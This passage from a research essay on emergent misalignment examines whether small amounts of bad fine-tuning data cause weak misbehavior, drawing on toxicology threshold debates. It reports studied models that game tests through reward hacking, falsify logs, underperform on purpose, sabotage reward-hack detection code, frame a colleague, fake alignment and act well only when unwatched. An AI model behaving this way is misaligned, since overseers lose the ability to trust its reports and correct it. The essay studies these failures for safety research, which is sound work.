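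Two other measurements changed at lower shares of bad data than the misalignment rate did. The internal "toxic persona" feature became more active with only 5% bad data, for both code and health advice. On a broader set of prompts, the models also needed less bad data to start writing vulnerable code than to start misbehaving in other ways. The researchers didn't treat 25% as a safe limit, because attackers have changed models' behavior with much smaller shares of bad data.

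A small 2026 experiment found a similar gap in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. The distance between their activations and those of a model trained on good advice was 28% of its full-dose value at a 5% dose, and 45% at a 10% dose. Judges flagged almost nothing below full dose on the original questions, and little below 50% on questions chosen to expose the problem. The 28% may be too high, because the experimenter measured cosine distance, which is never negative, so random differences between two training runs also increase it. A fair baseline would be the distance between two models both trained on good advice. This objection applies less to OpenAI's result, which is an increase in one particular feature, because random differences would lower that feature as often as they raised it.

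The highest reported threshold may result from how the researchers sampled answers. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, with between 10% and 90% of them correct. In finance, health and law, they noticed moral misalignment only when more than 75% of the data was incorrect, and with code they saw no effect at any mixture. But they tested at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. If the probability of a harmful opening word rose smoothly from near zero to 60% as the share of incorrect data grew, the model would never use that word while a harmless one was more likely, and would always use it after that. The results would then show a sudden step instead of a smooth rise. The paper is also inconsistent about small shares of incorrect data. In the abstract, the researchers report that 10 to 25% incorrect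 data did not harm moral alignment, but in the conclusion they warn of a dramatic drop in safety at 10%.

The usual cutoff for alignment scores can similarly make a steady decline look like a sudden step, because answers count as misaligned only once they score below 30.

The wording of the test prompts made an even bigger difference when Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary conversation. On the standard questions, GPT-4o's misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% at every share of insecure code up to 90%, so nearly all of the rise to Betley's 20% seems to happen between 90% and 100%. When the prompt asked for a Python string, however, the rate was already 22.3% at 20% insecure code, close to the 25.0% at 90%. A straight line from the 90% result to zero would have predicted 5.6%, a quarter of the measured rate. GPT-4.1 behaved similarly, with rates of 31.2%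 and 43.3%. Some misalignment remained even at 5% insecure code. The same training therefore appears to have a very high threshold when tested with the standard questions, but misalignment rises fastest at low doses when the prompts ask for a Python string.

This may also explain why OpenAI's models became misaligned at 75% insecure code while Dubiński's seemed fine at 90%. OpenAI's good and bad examples answered the same kind of coding request, so nothing in the request indicated which kind of answer to give. Dubiński's good examples were conversations, so a model can fit both kinds of example by behaving badly when code is involved and well everywhere else.

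Other measures of misbehavior change at much lower doses of misaligned data. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1% of the fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-7B was misaligned. The model's score on an honesty test fell 25% below the original model's, and more than 30% below that of a control trained only on the ordinary data. A score that starts well above zero can register changes that a count of malicious answers would miss. The experiments behind the 1% and 75% figures used different models, data and definitions of misbehavior, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of those differences.

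### One harmful answer in 10,000

The best evidence that misbehavior can continue at rates too low for the usual tests to detect comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company. Its researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on mixtures of good and bad medical advice, then told it "I've had enough of my husband" and asked what to do. When 5% of the training advice was bad, about one answer in 10,000 was harmful. A test with 1,000 answers would have had a 90% chance of finding no harmful ones.

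To make such answers easier to find, the researchers exaggerated what the fine-tuning had changed. For each possible next token, they calculated

amplified logit = logit after + α × (logit after − logit before),

where "before" and "after" refer to the fine-tuning and α is a positive number. They drew a token from the amplified scores, added it to the text, and repeated the calculation for the next one. With α = 0.3, one answer in 30 was harmful.

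For example, suppose a model is choosing between a harmful token and a harmless one, and fine-tuning raised the probability of the harmful token from 0.1% to 1%. In logits, the gap between the two tokens shrank from 6.9 to 4.6, a change of 2.3. Setting α to 0.3 shrinks the gap by another 0.7, to 3.9, which raises the probability to 2.0%. Setting α to 1 raises it to 9.3%. If a harmful answer depends on five such choices in a row, doubling each probability makes the whole answer about 30 times as likely.

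The amplified rate therefore depends on α, and Goodfire warns that the method finds unwanted behavior but would overestimate its prevalence. One in 30 is the rate in the amplified model, which nobody would release. Amplified rates also can't be compared across models, because the same α shifts the logits more where fine-tuning changed them more. Goodfire's researchers used an α of 0.3 in this experiment, 1 in another and 20 in a third. Estimating the real rate from an amplified one requires a further assumption, such as the straight line on a logarithmic scale that Pernice and Aranguri used.

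Even the unamplified rate of one in 10,000 is evidence that the bad advice had an effect only if a model with the same fine-tuning on good advice alone has a lower rate. Goodfire's account gives no figure for that model. Some of the answers the judge called harmful were fairly mild, such as advice to end the relationship immediately, and a model this small might occasionally say that anyway. Distinguishing one in 10,000 from half that rate would take nearly 500,000 answers from each model.

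Zero-dose rates can be surprisingly high. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, GPT-4o stayed aligned after training on correct synthetic advice, but a model trained on harmless Python functions written by people gave misaligned answers 2% of the time. Many of those answers were close to gibberish, and the rate fell below 1% when the researchers kept only models that were mostly coherent. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training on tasks that aren't necessarily harmful often shifts alignment scores. Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B became safer on average on questions about copyright, and in many categories the fine-tuned versions of one model differed from each other by more than the average shift. Researchers would therefore need several clean models, rather than one, as a baseline for a rate of one in 10,000.

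Another Goodfire experiment has a better baseline. The researchers followed OLMo 2 1B through reinforcement learning and repeatedly asked it for a hurtful remark about a birthday party. Before this training, the model refused all 50,000 requests. Afterward, it complied once in 100 answers.

| Share of training completed | Measured compliance | Straight line from the final rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 in 50,000 | 0 |
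| 5% | 0 in 50,000 | 25 in 50,000 |
| 30% | 1 in 300 | 1 in 333 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

The straight line is almost exactly right at 30% of the training and clearly wrong at 5%. When the researchers amplified the change at 5%, with α = 20, the model complied once in 25 answers, so the early training had already moved it toward complying. Without that result, the figures would suggest a threshold somewhere between 5% and 30%.

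The zeros might still be exact, because of how the software sampled tokens. In this experiment and the one on medical advice, Goodfire used a common setting called top-p, with a value of 0.95. At each step, the software keeps the most likely tokens, just enough to reach a total probability of 95%, and discards the rest. If the model can comply only by starting with a discarded token, the probability of compliance is exactly zero until training makes that token likely enough to keep. This is a true threshold, but a developer can change the setting that creates it. Running the same model without top-p could produce answers that were impossible in the original test.

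### How many thresholds can make a smooth curve

Crump and colleagues noted that cells with different thresholds can produce a smooth curve for a whole body, and the same reasoning applies to prompts. Suppose each prompt has its own threshold. Below it the model always answers well, and above it 20% of answers are misaligned. The average misalignment rate at dose d is then

A(d) = 20% × F(d),

where F(d) is the share of prompts whose threshold is below d. Even though every prompt has an abrupt threshold, the average rises gradually if the thresholds differ.

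The shape depends on how many prompts have very low thresholds. The table compares three distributions of thresholds. The first is spread evenly from 0 to 100% bad data. The "clustered" distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 50% and a standard deviation of a factor of three. The last is spread evenly from 30% to 100%.

| Share of bad data | Even, from 0% | Clustered around 50% | Even, from 30% |
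|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 14.7% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 5.7% |
| 25% | 5% | 5.3% | 0 |
| 5% | 1% | 0.36% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.004% | 0 |

If the prompts' thresholds are spread evenly from zero, the average is a straight line through the origin, as the linear no-threshold model predicts. If no prompt has a threshold below 30%, the average has a threshold at 30% too. The clustered thresholds give almost the same rates as the straight line at 25% and 50% bad data, but at 1% their rate is about 50 times lower. So variation in thresholds smooths the curve, but there is some effect at a very low dose only if a few prompts are very sensitive.

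Some prompts elicit misbehavior more readily than others. In Goodfire's tests, the rate of harmful answers differed by several orders of magnitude between prompts, and a request for a Python string made Dubiński's models misbehave at doses that otherwise had no visible effect. Users send far more varied prompts than any test contains, so the curve for a deployed model is probably smoother than the one for eight questions and probably starts to rise at a lower dose.

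Some questions, however, have no fixed threshold in the ordinary sense, because the model's answers get safer as the bad data increases past an intermediate dose. To check that these peaks in misalignment were real, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three doses, and the confidence intervals for the peak and the trough did not overlap.

Training runs can also differ in their thresholds, since the same data misaligned some of Schreiber and Goldstein's models in one run but not in the other. Averaging over runs gives a smooth curve for the risk a developer takes before training. But if one run in 100 goes badly wrong, the finished model will be either badly misaligned or good, rather than an average of the two.

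### The case for real thresholds

Some changes during training are abrupt enough to suggest a threshold. In Schreiber and Goldstein's DeepSeek run, for example, alignment fell sharply after step 8. For backdoors, the number of bad documents matters more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model may need a minimum number of training steps on such documents before it learns the backdoor. If so, adding more good data wouldn't keep the model below the threshold.

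An abrupt rise alone is weak evidence of a threshold, because a rate that rises smoothly in log-odds also looks flat and then steep when plotted as a percentage. In the earlier example, the rate rises from one in a million to 50%, but it is only 0.1% at half the full dose and 3% at three-quarters.

A better argument is that a few good examples can repair a misaligned model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, researchers misaligned GPT-4o by training it on 6,000 insecure programs, then trained it further on secure ones. After 35 steps, or about 120 examples, only one ambiguous answer still counted as misaligned. When they used correct health advice instead, 0.5% of answers were still misaligned after the same number of steps. This suggests that the good data in an ordinary training set should easily cancel a small amount of contamination.

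But their own mixtures show that good examples evidently do more when they come last. The set with 75% insecure code contained 1,500 secure programs, more than ten times as many as the repair needed, and it still produced mild misalignment. The repair also used batches of four examples, while the team's fine-tuning normally used batches of 64. At 64 per batch, 6,000 examples take about 94 steps, so 35 steps of repair is more good training than the number of examples suggests.

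To create a threshold, repair also has to remove small effects completely and fail only on large ones. Suppose instead that good data removes 99% of the added tendency to misbehave, however large it was. The remaining 1% is still proportional to the original dose, so the curve has a lower slope but no threshold. For much the same reason, radiation scientists disagree about whether DNA repair creates a threshold.

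The evidence so far suggests that repair is incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned GPT-4o models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation, more than the number of insecure programs used to misalign them. Afterward, 0.1% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 0.41% when the prompt asked for a Python string, compared with zero for the original GPT-4o. They also cite Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment, in which safety training on chat prompts eliminated misalignment in chat tests but left up to 70% of it in some tests where the model acted as an agent. When OpenAI's researchers repaired their insecure-code model by training it on health advice, the toxic persona feature became less active but stayed above its original level.

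A strict threshold is unlikely in a model that samples at temperature 1 without discarding any tokens, because almost any change to the weights raises or lowers the probability of a harmful answer at least slightly. These experiments could establish something closer to Puskin's "effective threshold" for radiation, a dose below which the added risk is too small to matter. How small the added risk has to be depends on how many answers the model will give and how much harm one bad answer can do.

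### An internal shift without bad behavior

When 5% of the training data was bad, OpenAI's models had a more active toxic persona feature but no measured misalignment. Whether to call such a model weakly misaligned depends on why the test found no misalignment. The model may misbehave too rarely for the test to detect, or only in situations the test left out. Or it may have changed internally in a way that doesn't affect its behavior.

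In one case the test left out the situations in which the model misbehaved. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to cheat on programming tests, for example by skipping them. It scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a version trained on honest solutions. On other tests, the cheating model was more likely than the honest one to claim results that required tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks that stood in the way of its goal. The more active feature was a useful warning of misbehavior that the main test didn't detect.

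Other shifts have little to do with misbehavior. In some of the models that Nghiem and colleagues studied (Llama and Gemma), training on ordinary math problems moved the activations in nearly the same direction as training on bad medical advice, though not as far. Distance stopped being useful as a warning sign when they retrained all the weights instead of a small adapter, because the activations had moved about as far as they ever would by step 10. Their seven-trait monitor did better, flagging a problem no later than the behavioral test in 20 of 24 runs that became dangerous.

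The models that OpenAI trained on human-written data gave some misaligned answers while the toxic persona feature was only weakly active, so a normal reading on that feature doesn't rule out misbehavior.

An internal shift is therefore better treated as a measure of dose, or as a risk factor, than as misbehavior itself. Similarly, DNA damage makes cancer more likely but isn't cancer. The shift becomes evidence of a weak case of misbehavior once someone shows that it makes bad answers to some realistic prompt more likely, even if their probability is only one in 10,000.

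## Whether strong and weak misbehavior have the same cause

The curves discussed so far mostly assume that one process produces misbehavior and that a larger dose strengthens it. But a large dose may start a process that a small dose never does. Such a mechanism shift would make premise 4 of the company's argument false, because the strong case and the target model would misbehave for different reasons. Toxicologists have argued about mechanism shifts for decades, and their best-known example is an artificial sweetener.

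### Saccharin and the regrowth of dead tissue

In experiments in the 1970s, male rats fed a diet of at least 5% sodium saccharin developed bladder tumors. A person would have to drink hundreds of cans of diet soda a day to get a comparable dose. Canada banned saccharin as a food additive in 1977. The US Food and Drug Administration proposed a ban, but Congress blocked it and required a warning label instead.

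The pathologist Samuel Cohen and others later worked out why the rats got cancer. Very large amounts of saccharin change the chemistry of rat urine so that a solid containing calcium phosphate forms in the bladder. The solid kills cells in the bladder lining, the surviving cells divide to replace them, and after many months some of the dividing cells become tumors. Saccharin itself doesn't react with DNA, and human urine is much less prone to forming the solid. In 2000 the US government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens, and Congress dropped the warning label.

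If we extrapolate in a straight line from the rat experiments down to a dose of zero, we would expect saccharin to cause a few bladder cancers among people who put it in their coffee. If Cohen's explanation is right, we should expect it to cause none, because the process that caused the rats' tumors doesn't start at such low doses.

In 1990, Bruce Ames and Lois Swirsky Gold argued in *Science* that many other animal tests had the same flaw. About half of the chemicals that toxicologists had tested in rats and mice caused cancer, including about half of the natural ones. The tests typically used the maximum tolerated dose, roughly the highest dose an animal can take throughout its life without serious poisoning. Ames and Gold proposed that such high doses kill cells and force the survivors to keep dividing. A cell that divides before it has repaired its DNA can turn temporary damage into a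 permanent mutation, so constant division causes cancer even if the chemical doesn't damage DNA directly. At the doses people receive, few cells die, so most of the extra risk would disappear.

Critics replied that the figure of half was misleading because toxicologists had often chosen to test chemicals they already suspected. Bernard Weinstein, also in *Science*, objected that cell division is only one factor in cancer. The lining of the small intestine, for example, renews itself every few days but rarely develops tumors. More direct evidence had come in 1988, when David Hoel, a co-author of the 1976 paper on background processes, and colleagues reviewed US government tests of 99 chemicals. Of the 53 that caused cancer, only seven had damaged the affected organs in a way that could explain all the tumors.

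Forced regrowth explains the tumors caused by some chemicals but not others, so toxicologists have to look for signs of it in each case. The straight line still fails for saccharin despite Hoel's result, but that failure doesn't show that the other tests were wrong.

### A model with two routes to misbehavior

Suppose bad training data can make a language model misbehave by two routes. Any amount of bad data makes careless answers slightly more common, in proportion to the dose. A large amount also makes the model adopt a malicious character. If d is the dose as a fraction of the full dose, let the rate of misbehavior be

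0.003d + 0.3d⁴,

where the first term is the careless route and the second is the malicious one. The table gives the number of bad answers per million.

| Dose | Careless route | Malicious route | Total | Share from malicious route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,000 | 300,000 | 303,000 | 99% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 18,750 | 20,250 | 93% |
| 20% | 600 | 480 | 1,080 | 44% |
| 5% | 150 | 2 | 152 | 1% |

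Scaling down in a straight line from the full dose predicts about 15,000 bad answers per million at a 5% dose, which is 100 times the actual rate. Adding a second strong case can instead lead to an underestimate. Halving the dose from 100% to 50% cuts the rate by a factor of 15. If every further halving did the same, the rate at a 5% dose would be about 2.5 per million, which is one-sixtieth of the actual rate.

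A mechanism shift also distorts tests of remedies. At full dose, a remedy that completely blocks the malicious route looks nearly perfect, because it reduces the rate of bad answers from 303,000 per million to 3,000. At a 5% dose, it reduces the rate only from 152 to 150. A remedy for carelessness would prevent 99% of the bad answers at a 5% dose but only 1% at full dose, so researchers who tested it at full dose would probably think it useless and abandon it.

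Researchers can detect the shift by testing a remedy at more than one dose. If the remedy for malice still removed 99% of misbehavior at half the dose, a sample of 5,000 answers would contain about one bad answer. In this example, it would contain seven or eight. The remedy still removes most misbehavior, but the share it misses has risen about sevenfold, which suggests that a second cause is becoming more important.

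### Evidence for a shared bad character

Whether emergent misalignment has one cause or several is an open question, and most of the evidence comes from looking for the same internal change in models with different training. The largest search is in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. The OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that breaks a model's activations down into features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can recognize, such as a topic or a tone. This autoencoder had 2.1 million of them, and the researchers narrowed them down in four steps:

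1. Fine-tune GPT-4o on bad answers, and compare each feature's average activity on the test prompts before and after.
2. Keep the 1,000 features whose activity rose the most.
3. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of these features, and keep the ones that make it misaligned.
4. Steer the misaligned models in the opposite direction, and check that they behave better.

Ten features passed, and the toxic persona feature had the strongest effect. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. The change in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned versions of GPT-4o from the well-behaved ones, whether the researchers had trained them on code or advice.

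The researchers propose that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, some of them bad. In their account, fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, and those characters also do many other bad things. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for incorrect answers, its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona. If the researchers are right, a small amount of bad data could slightly strengthen the same characters, which fits the feature's rise at only 5% bad data.

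Anna Soligo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a simpler tool in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They averaged a misaligned model's activations over misaligned answers and subtracted the average over aligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to an ordinary model made it misaligned, and removing it from several other misaligned models made them behave better. They also compared directions from models trained on different bad advice, and most had a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

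### Different data, different misbehavior

The same OpenAI paper contains evidence that exaggerating the data changes the kind of misbehavior as well as the amount. For each of eight subjects, including health and car maintenance, the researchers wrote one set of obviously incorrect answers and one of subtly incorrect answers. The obvious answers were often cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor, while the subtle ones had more technical detail and were harder to spot. The subtle data caused slightly more misalignment on average, so making the errors more obvious did not simply strengthen the effect.

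The researchers then sorted each model's bad answers into categories to get what they call a misalignment profile. Models trained on subtly incorrect advice were less likely to recommend crimes or give absurd, satirical answers. Features for sarcasm tended to activate in the models trained on obvious errors, while a feature for understatement tended to activate in those trained on subtle ones. Models trained on insecure code had the most unusual profile. They misbehaved less in every category but talked more about control and violating people's privacy.

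No single feature reproduced the profile of any of these models. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more crimes but not make more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm did increase factual errors. A fine-tuned model therefore seems to combine several bad tendencies, in proportions that depend on the data. Mistakes that slip into a real dataset are more likely to be subtle than obvious, so if the company builds a strong case from obvious errors, it could overrepresent sarcasm and underrepresent the other tendencies.

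Two further experiments in the paper show that some weak misalignment has little to do with a toxic persona. The first used the models trained on human-written answers, in which the toxic persona feature was only weakly active. Models trained on bad human answers were only slightly and inconsistently worse than models trained on good ones. The misaligned answers appeared after only five to ten training steps, along with many incoherent ones. When GPT-4o lightly rewrote the same human answers, often almost imperceptibly, the models trained on them were more coherent and better behaved. The researchers think training on text unlike the model's own made it produce garbled answers, a few of which happened to look malicious.

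The second experiment started from a helpful-only GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers 7% of the time before fine-tuning. About half of these recommended suicide to people who had asked for help with an ordinary problem. Fine-tuning on harmless human-written data, or on examples of cheating at programming tests, as much as tripled the rate, but nearly all the bad answers were still of the kinds the model gave before. Fine-tuning on bad advice made the model misbehave in all kinds of ways. A misalignment rate of around 20% can therefore come from training that amplified an existing flaw or from a much broader change, and a judge that only counts bad answers could not tell the two apart.

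### Directions that don't match

The strongest objection to a single shared cause comes from Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They point out that the bad medical, financial and sports advice in the earlier comparisons all has the same format, a user asking for advice. When they also used data in the form of code, the directions no longer matched:

| Model | Training sets compared | Average cosine similarity |
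|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences written as code | −0.12 |

Moving the same content from the advice format to the code format reduced the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average.

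Low similarity doesn't rule out a shared cause, because a direction computed from whole answers also captures their subject and style. If each of two models' directions consists of one unit of the same bad character and three units of something specific to its own dataset, their cosine similarity is only 1/(1² + 3²) = 0.1.

One of Li and colleagues' results is harder to explain this way. A version of Olmo trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code version of Olmo raised it to 15.28%. If the insecure-code direction contained a little of the shared bad character and a lot of irrelevant material, removing it should have helped slightly or done nothing. Perhaps that direction overlaps with something that was suppressing the medical model's misbehavior,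 or perhaps removing it damaged the model in some more general way. Removing many random directions of the same kind would help distinguish these explanations. In either case, a remedy developed on one strong case more than tripled the rate of misaligned answers in another, although both came from the same original model.

Li and colleagues also dispute the idea that fine-tuning gives a model a bad character. They found that fine-tuned models gave more evil answers to test prompts that were closer to the training prompts, as measured in the original model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and evil answers was −0.73. They calculated this using groups of up to 20 prompts, so individual prompts are less predictable. When they instead told ordinary models to act evil, the average correlation was only −0.08.

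That average hides large differences between models. In Olmo, the correlation was nearly the same when the researchers told the model to be evil (−0.66) as when they fine-tuned it on insecure code (−0.65). Fine-tuning could also teach a model to play a bad character mainly in situations that resemble its training data, as the models that misbehave when asked for a Python string seem to do. The correlation with distance is therefore good evidence against a bad character that the model plays in every situation, but it is compatible with one that depends on context.

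### A test for shared components

Two models could have similar internal directions but compute them differently. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared parts in three versions of the small model Qwen2.5-3B, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. For each version, they copied the output of one head at a time into the original model and measured how far this moved the original model's activations toward misalignment. They tested 368 heads this way and kept the five with the largest effect.

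Three heads were in the top five for all three models. If the rankings were random, the three lists would have about 0.001 heads in common on average. Some of the overlap may come from the method, though, because Haseeb and Tahir used the same layer and the same pairs of answers for every model, and the medical model had written all the answers.

The next test doesn't depend on the rankings being unbiased. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model, and compared the result with replacing random heads from the same layers:

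| Training data | Misaligned answers, no replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

They also transplanted the three shared heads' outputs from one misaligned model into another. On average, the transplants had between 59% and 119% of the effect of the recipient's own heads on its preference for misaligned answers, so the heads evidently function similarly in all three models.

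This is good evidence for a partly shared mechanism, but it comes from nine prompts and from the kind of data on which Li and colleagues also found similar directions. The medical model still gave misaligned answers more than half as often as before, so other components matter too. The comparison is also between strong cases, and a weak case may work differently even if the strong ones work alike. Similarly, many chemicals could cause tumors at near-poisonous doses by killing cells, but that wouldn't show what a trace of them does. To test premise 4 more directly, a researcher could dilute the bad advice with good advice and check whether replacing the same five heads still removes the same fraction of the misbehavior.

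### Misbehavior from realistic training

Another way to test for a shared cause is to compare these organisms with models that became misaligned in more ordinary training. The main example is Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment, which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues published in November 2025 as *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Before the reinforcement learning, they told the model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in synthetic documents or in its prompt. One hack was to make the program exit with a success signal before any tests ran.

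Once the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways nobody had trained it to. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

In inoculation prompting, one of the remedies, researchers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misalignment disappeared. The teaching control in the insecure-code experiment had a similar effect, which is a reason to think that fine-tuning on bad code and learning to cheat share part of their mechanism.

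In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both the misalignment and the remedy in Llama-3.3-70B, using 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. They then tried to give the model the same reassurance before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model appeared to accept this, as it spoke favorably of reward hacking, defended the view in debates and approved of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents.

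The same message prevented misalignment when it was in the prompt but seemed to increase it when it was in earlier training data. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the existing association between cheating and being bad that they were meant to break. A researcher who only questioned the two kinds of model about cheating would have expected both to stay aligned. Similar answers are therefore weak evidence that two models share a mechanism.

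Golechha and colleagues argue that a realistic organism should share a mechanism with its target because, if both come from roughly the same training process, their internal representations should roughly match. The argument is sensible, but in their own experiments a similar process had quite different results in different models. One of their most misaligned models, a version of Olmo-7B that learned to cheat, also framed a colleague for a financial violation in 65% of tests, although only 2.5% of its answers to Betley's questions were misaligned. GPT-OSS-120B also learned to cheat when its prompt included hints about the hacks, but it became hardly any more misaligned. Jose and Stastny report that inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit in these models.

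Misbehavior in actual products looks less like the result of a bad character. In March 2026, OpenAI reported on the reinforcement learning it used to improve o3's abilities before any safety training. During this training, the model increasingly reasoned about how its work would be graded or monitored. It often took misaligned actions in test scenarios, but its written reasoning never showed a misaligned persona, and it gave no misaligned answers on a subset of the tests from Anthropic's study. However, it had rarely succeeded at reward hacking in training, so these results don't contradict Anthropic's finding that learning to hack leads to misalignment.

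The same model allows a comparison of a strong case with a weak one. In a scenario where o3 could falsify a log to avoid a penalty, it did so 95.2% of the time before safety training and 0.7% of the time in the released version. Its reasoning about graders and monitors fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, but OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had acquired better motives or had stopped writing such thoughts down. In another scenario, where a high score would prevent the model's release, deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. A researcher who treated the earlier version as simply a more extreme form of the released one would therefore wrongly expect it to underperform more often.

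Anthropic found a similar pattern in a model that cheated much more. According to its August 2026 risk report, researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on a large and varied set of real reward hacks. The model acted harmfully and deceptively when it expected this to earn a high reward. When nothing suggested that anyone was grading it, it appeared aligned and showed no signs of the usual emergent misalignment.

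A model with a bad character and a model that seeks reward can produce the same alarming transcript, but they should misbehave in different situations. A model with a bad character might advise a bored user to do something dangerous, even though this earns no reward. A reward-seeking model should behave well in casual conversation and cheat when it thinks it can fool a grader. Models trained on insecure code, and similar models, are strong examples of bad character. The evidence from o3 and Opus 4.8 suggests that developers who train heavily with reinforcement learning have more reason to worry about reward-seeking, and they may learn little about it from experiments that suppress a toxic persona.

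### The extrapolator's circle

Philosophers of biology have described a general version of this problem. In *Brute Science* (1996), Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks argued that an experiment on an animal supports a conclusion about people only if the relevant causes work the same way in both. Researchers can't assume this, because evolution often gives two species organs that do the same job in different ways. They have to check by studying the mechanism in people, which seems to make the animal experiment unnecessary. Daniel Steel later named this problem the extrapolator's circle.

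The company faces the same circular problem. It wants to learn from a strong case why its own model might misbehave, but to know that the lesson applies, it must already know why its own model misbehaves.

Steel replies in *Across the Boundaries* (2008) that researchers can establish enough similarity without knowing everything about the target. Using what Steel calls comparative process tracing, they first work out the mechanism in the animal, step by step. Then they compare the animal with people only at the steps where the two are likely to differ. If any difference at an earlier step would have to show up at a later one, they can check the later step and skip the earlier ones.

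One of Steel's examples is aflatoxin, a poison from mold that grows on peanuts and corn. It readily causes liver cancer in rats but hardly ever in mice. In both animals, liver enzymes convert aflatoxin into a form that binds to DNA, but mice have another enzyme that is very good at neutralizing this form before it binds. Researchers can measure how well human liver tissue neutralizes it, and how much of it binds to human DNA, without waiting to see who gets cancer. Such comparisons indicate that rats are a better guide to humans than mice are. The rat experiments are still useful because they showed which steps to compare.

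Toxicologists investigated saccharin in much the same way, with the opposite outcome. Once the rat experiments had revealed the solid in the urine, they could ask whether it also forms in people.

Jeremy Howick, Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson objected in 2013 that medical researchers seldom understand a mechanism well enough to use Steel's method, and that known mechanisms sometimes behave in unexpected ways. Both objections also apply to emergent misalignment. Steel's method requires a list of the mechanism's steps, but researchers have so far found only some features, directions and attention heads that account for part of the effect.

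### How far access to a model's internals helps

A developer can make comparisons that a toxicologist can't. It can run a model organism and its target on the same prompt, copy an activation from one to the other, and repeat the test thousands of times without harming anyone. It can also build the organism from the target, so that both start with the same components. Haseeb and Tahir could compare particular heads only because their three models had a common origin.

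Internal access is especially useful when the target misbehaves too rarely to study by sampling. Haseeb and Tahir calculated the probability each model assigned to prewritten pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. A developer could do the same with a target that gives one bad answer in 10,000, suppress the suspected heads or features, and see whether the bad answers become less probable. This would show whether the mechanism from the strong case operates in the target. It would not measure how often the target misbehaves, since a model can assign a lower probability to one bad answer and still produce others.

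Researchers can also use model organisms to check an instrument before applying it to the target. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. An agent that was looking for the coin would behave the same way unless someone moved it.

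Their method does something similar with beliefs. They train copies of a model on synthetic documents about what authorities such as the user and the grader want, then measure whose wishes the model follows. They first tested whether the method could identify the right authority in three organisms, each built to please a known one. Using organisms this way largely avoids the circularity, because the evidence about the target's motives comes from the target itself. But the method assumes that beliefs learned from synthetic documents work like any other beliefs, and Jose and Stastny's experiment gives some reason for caution about that.

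The most serious limit of a comparison is that it starts from the mechanism in the strong case. In the two-route example, researchers who study the model at full dose will find the malicious route, since it produces 99% of the bad answers. If they then look for that route in a model at a 5% dose, they will correctly find that it is almost inactive and produces about two bad answers per million. They could easily conclude that the weak model is safe, even though the careless route, which they had no reason to look for, produces another 150 bad answers per million.

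One way to find the other route is to suppress the malicious one in the strong case and study the misbehavior that remains. Interventions usually leave some misbehavior. Replacing five heads left more than half of the medical model's misalignment, and when Nadaf removed persona directions from a finished model, about two-thirds remained. A cause that matters more at low doses would be found in this remainder, which researchers have tended to treat as a shortcoming of the intervention.

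## Side effects of construction, and whether tools that catch strong cases catch weak ones

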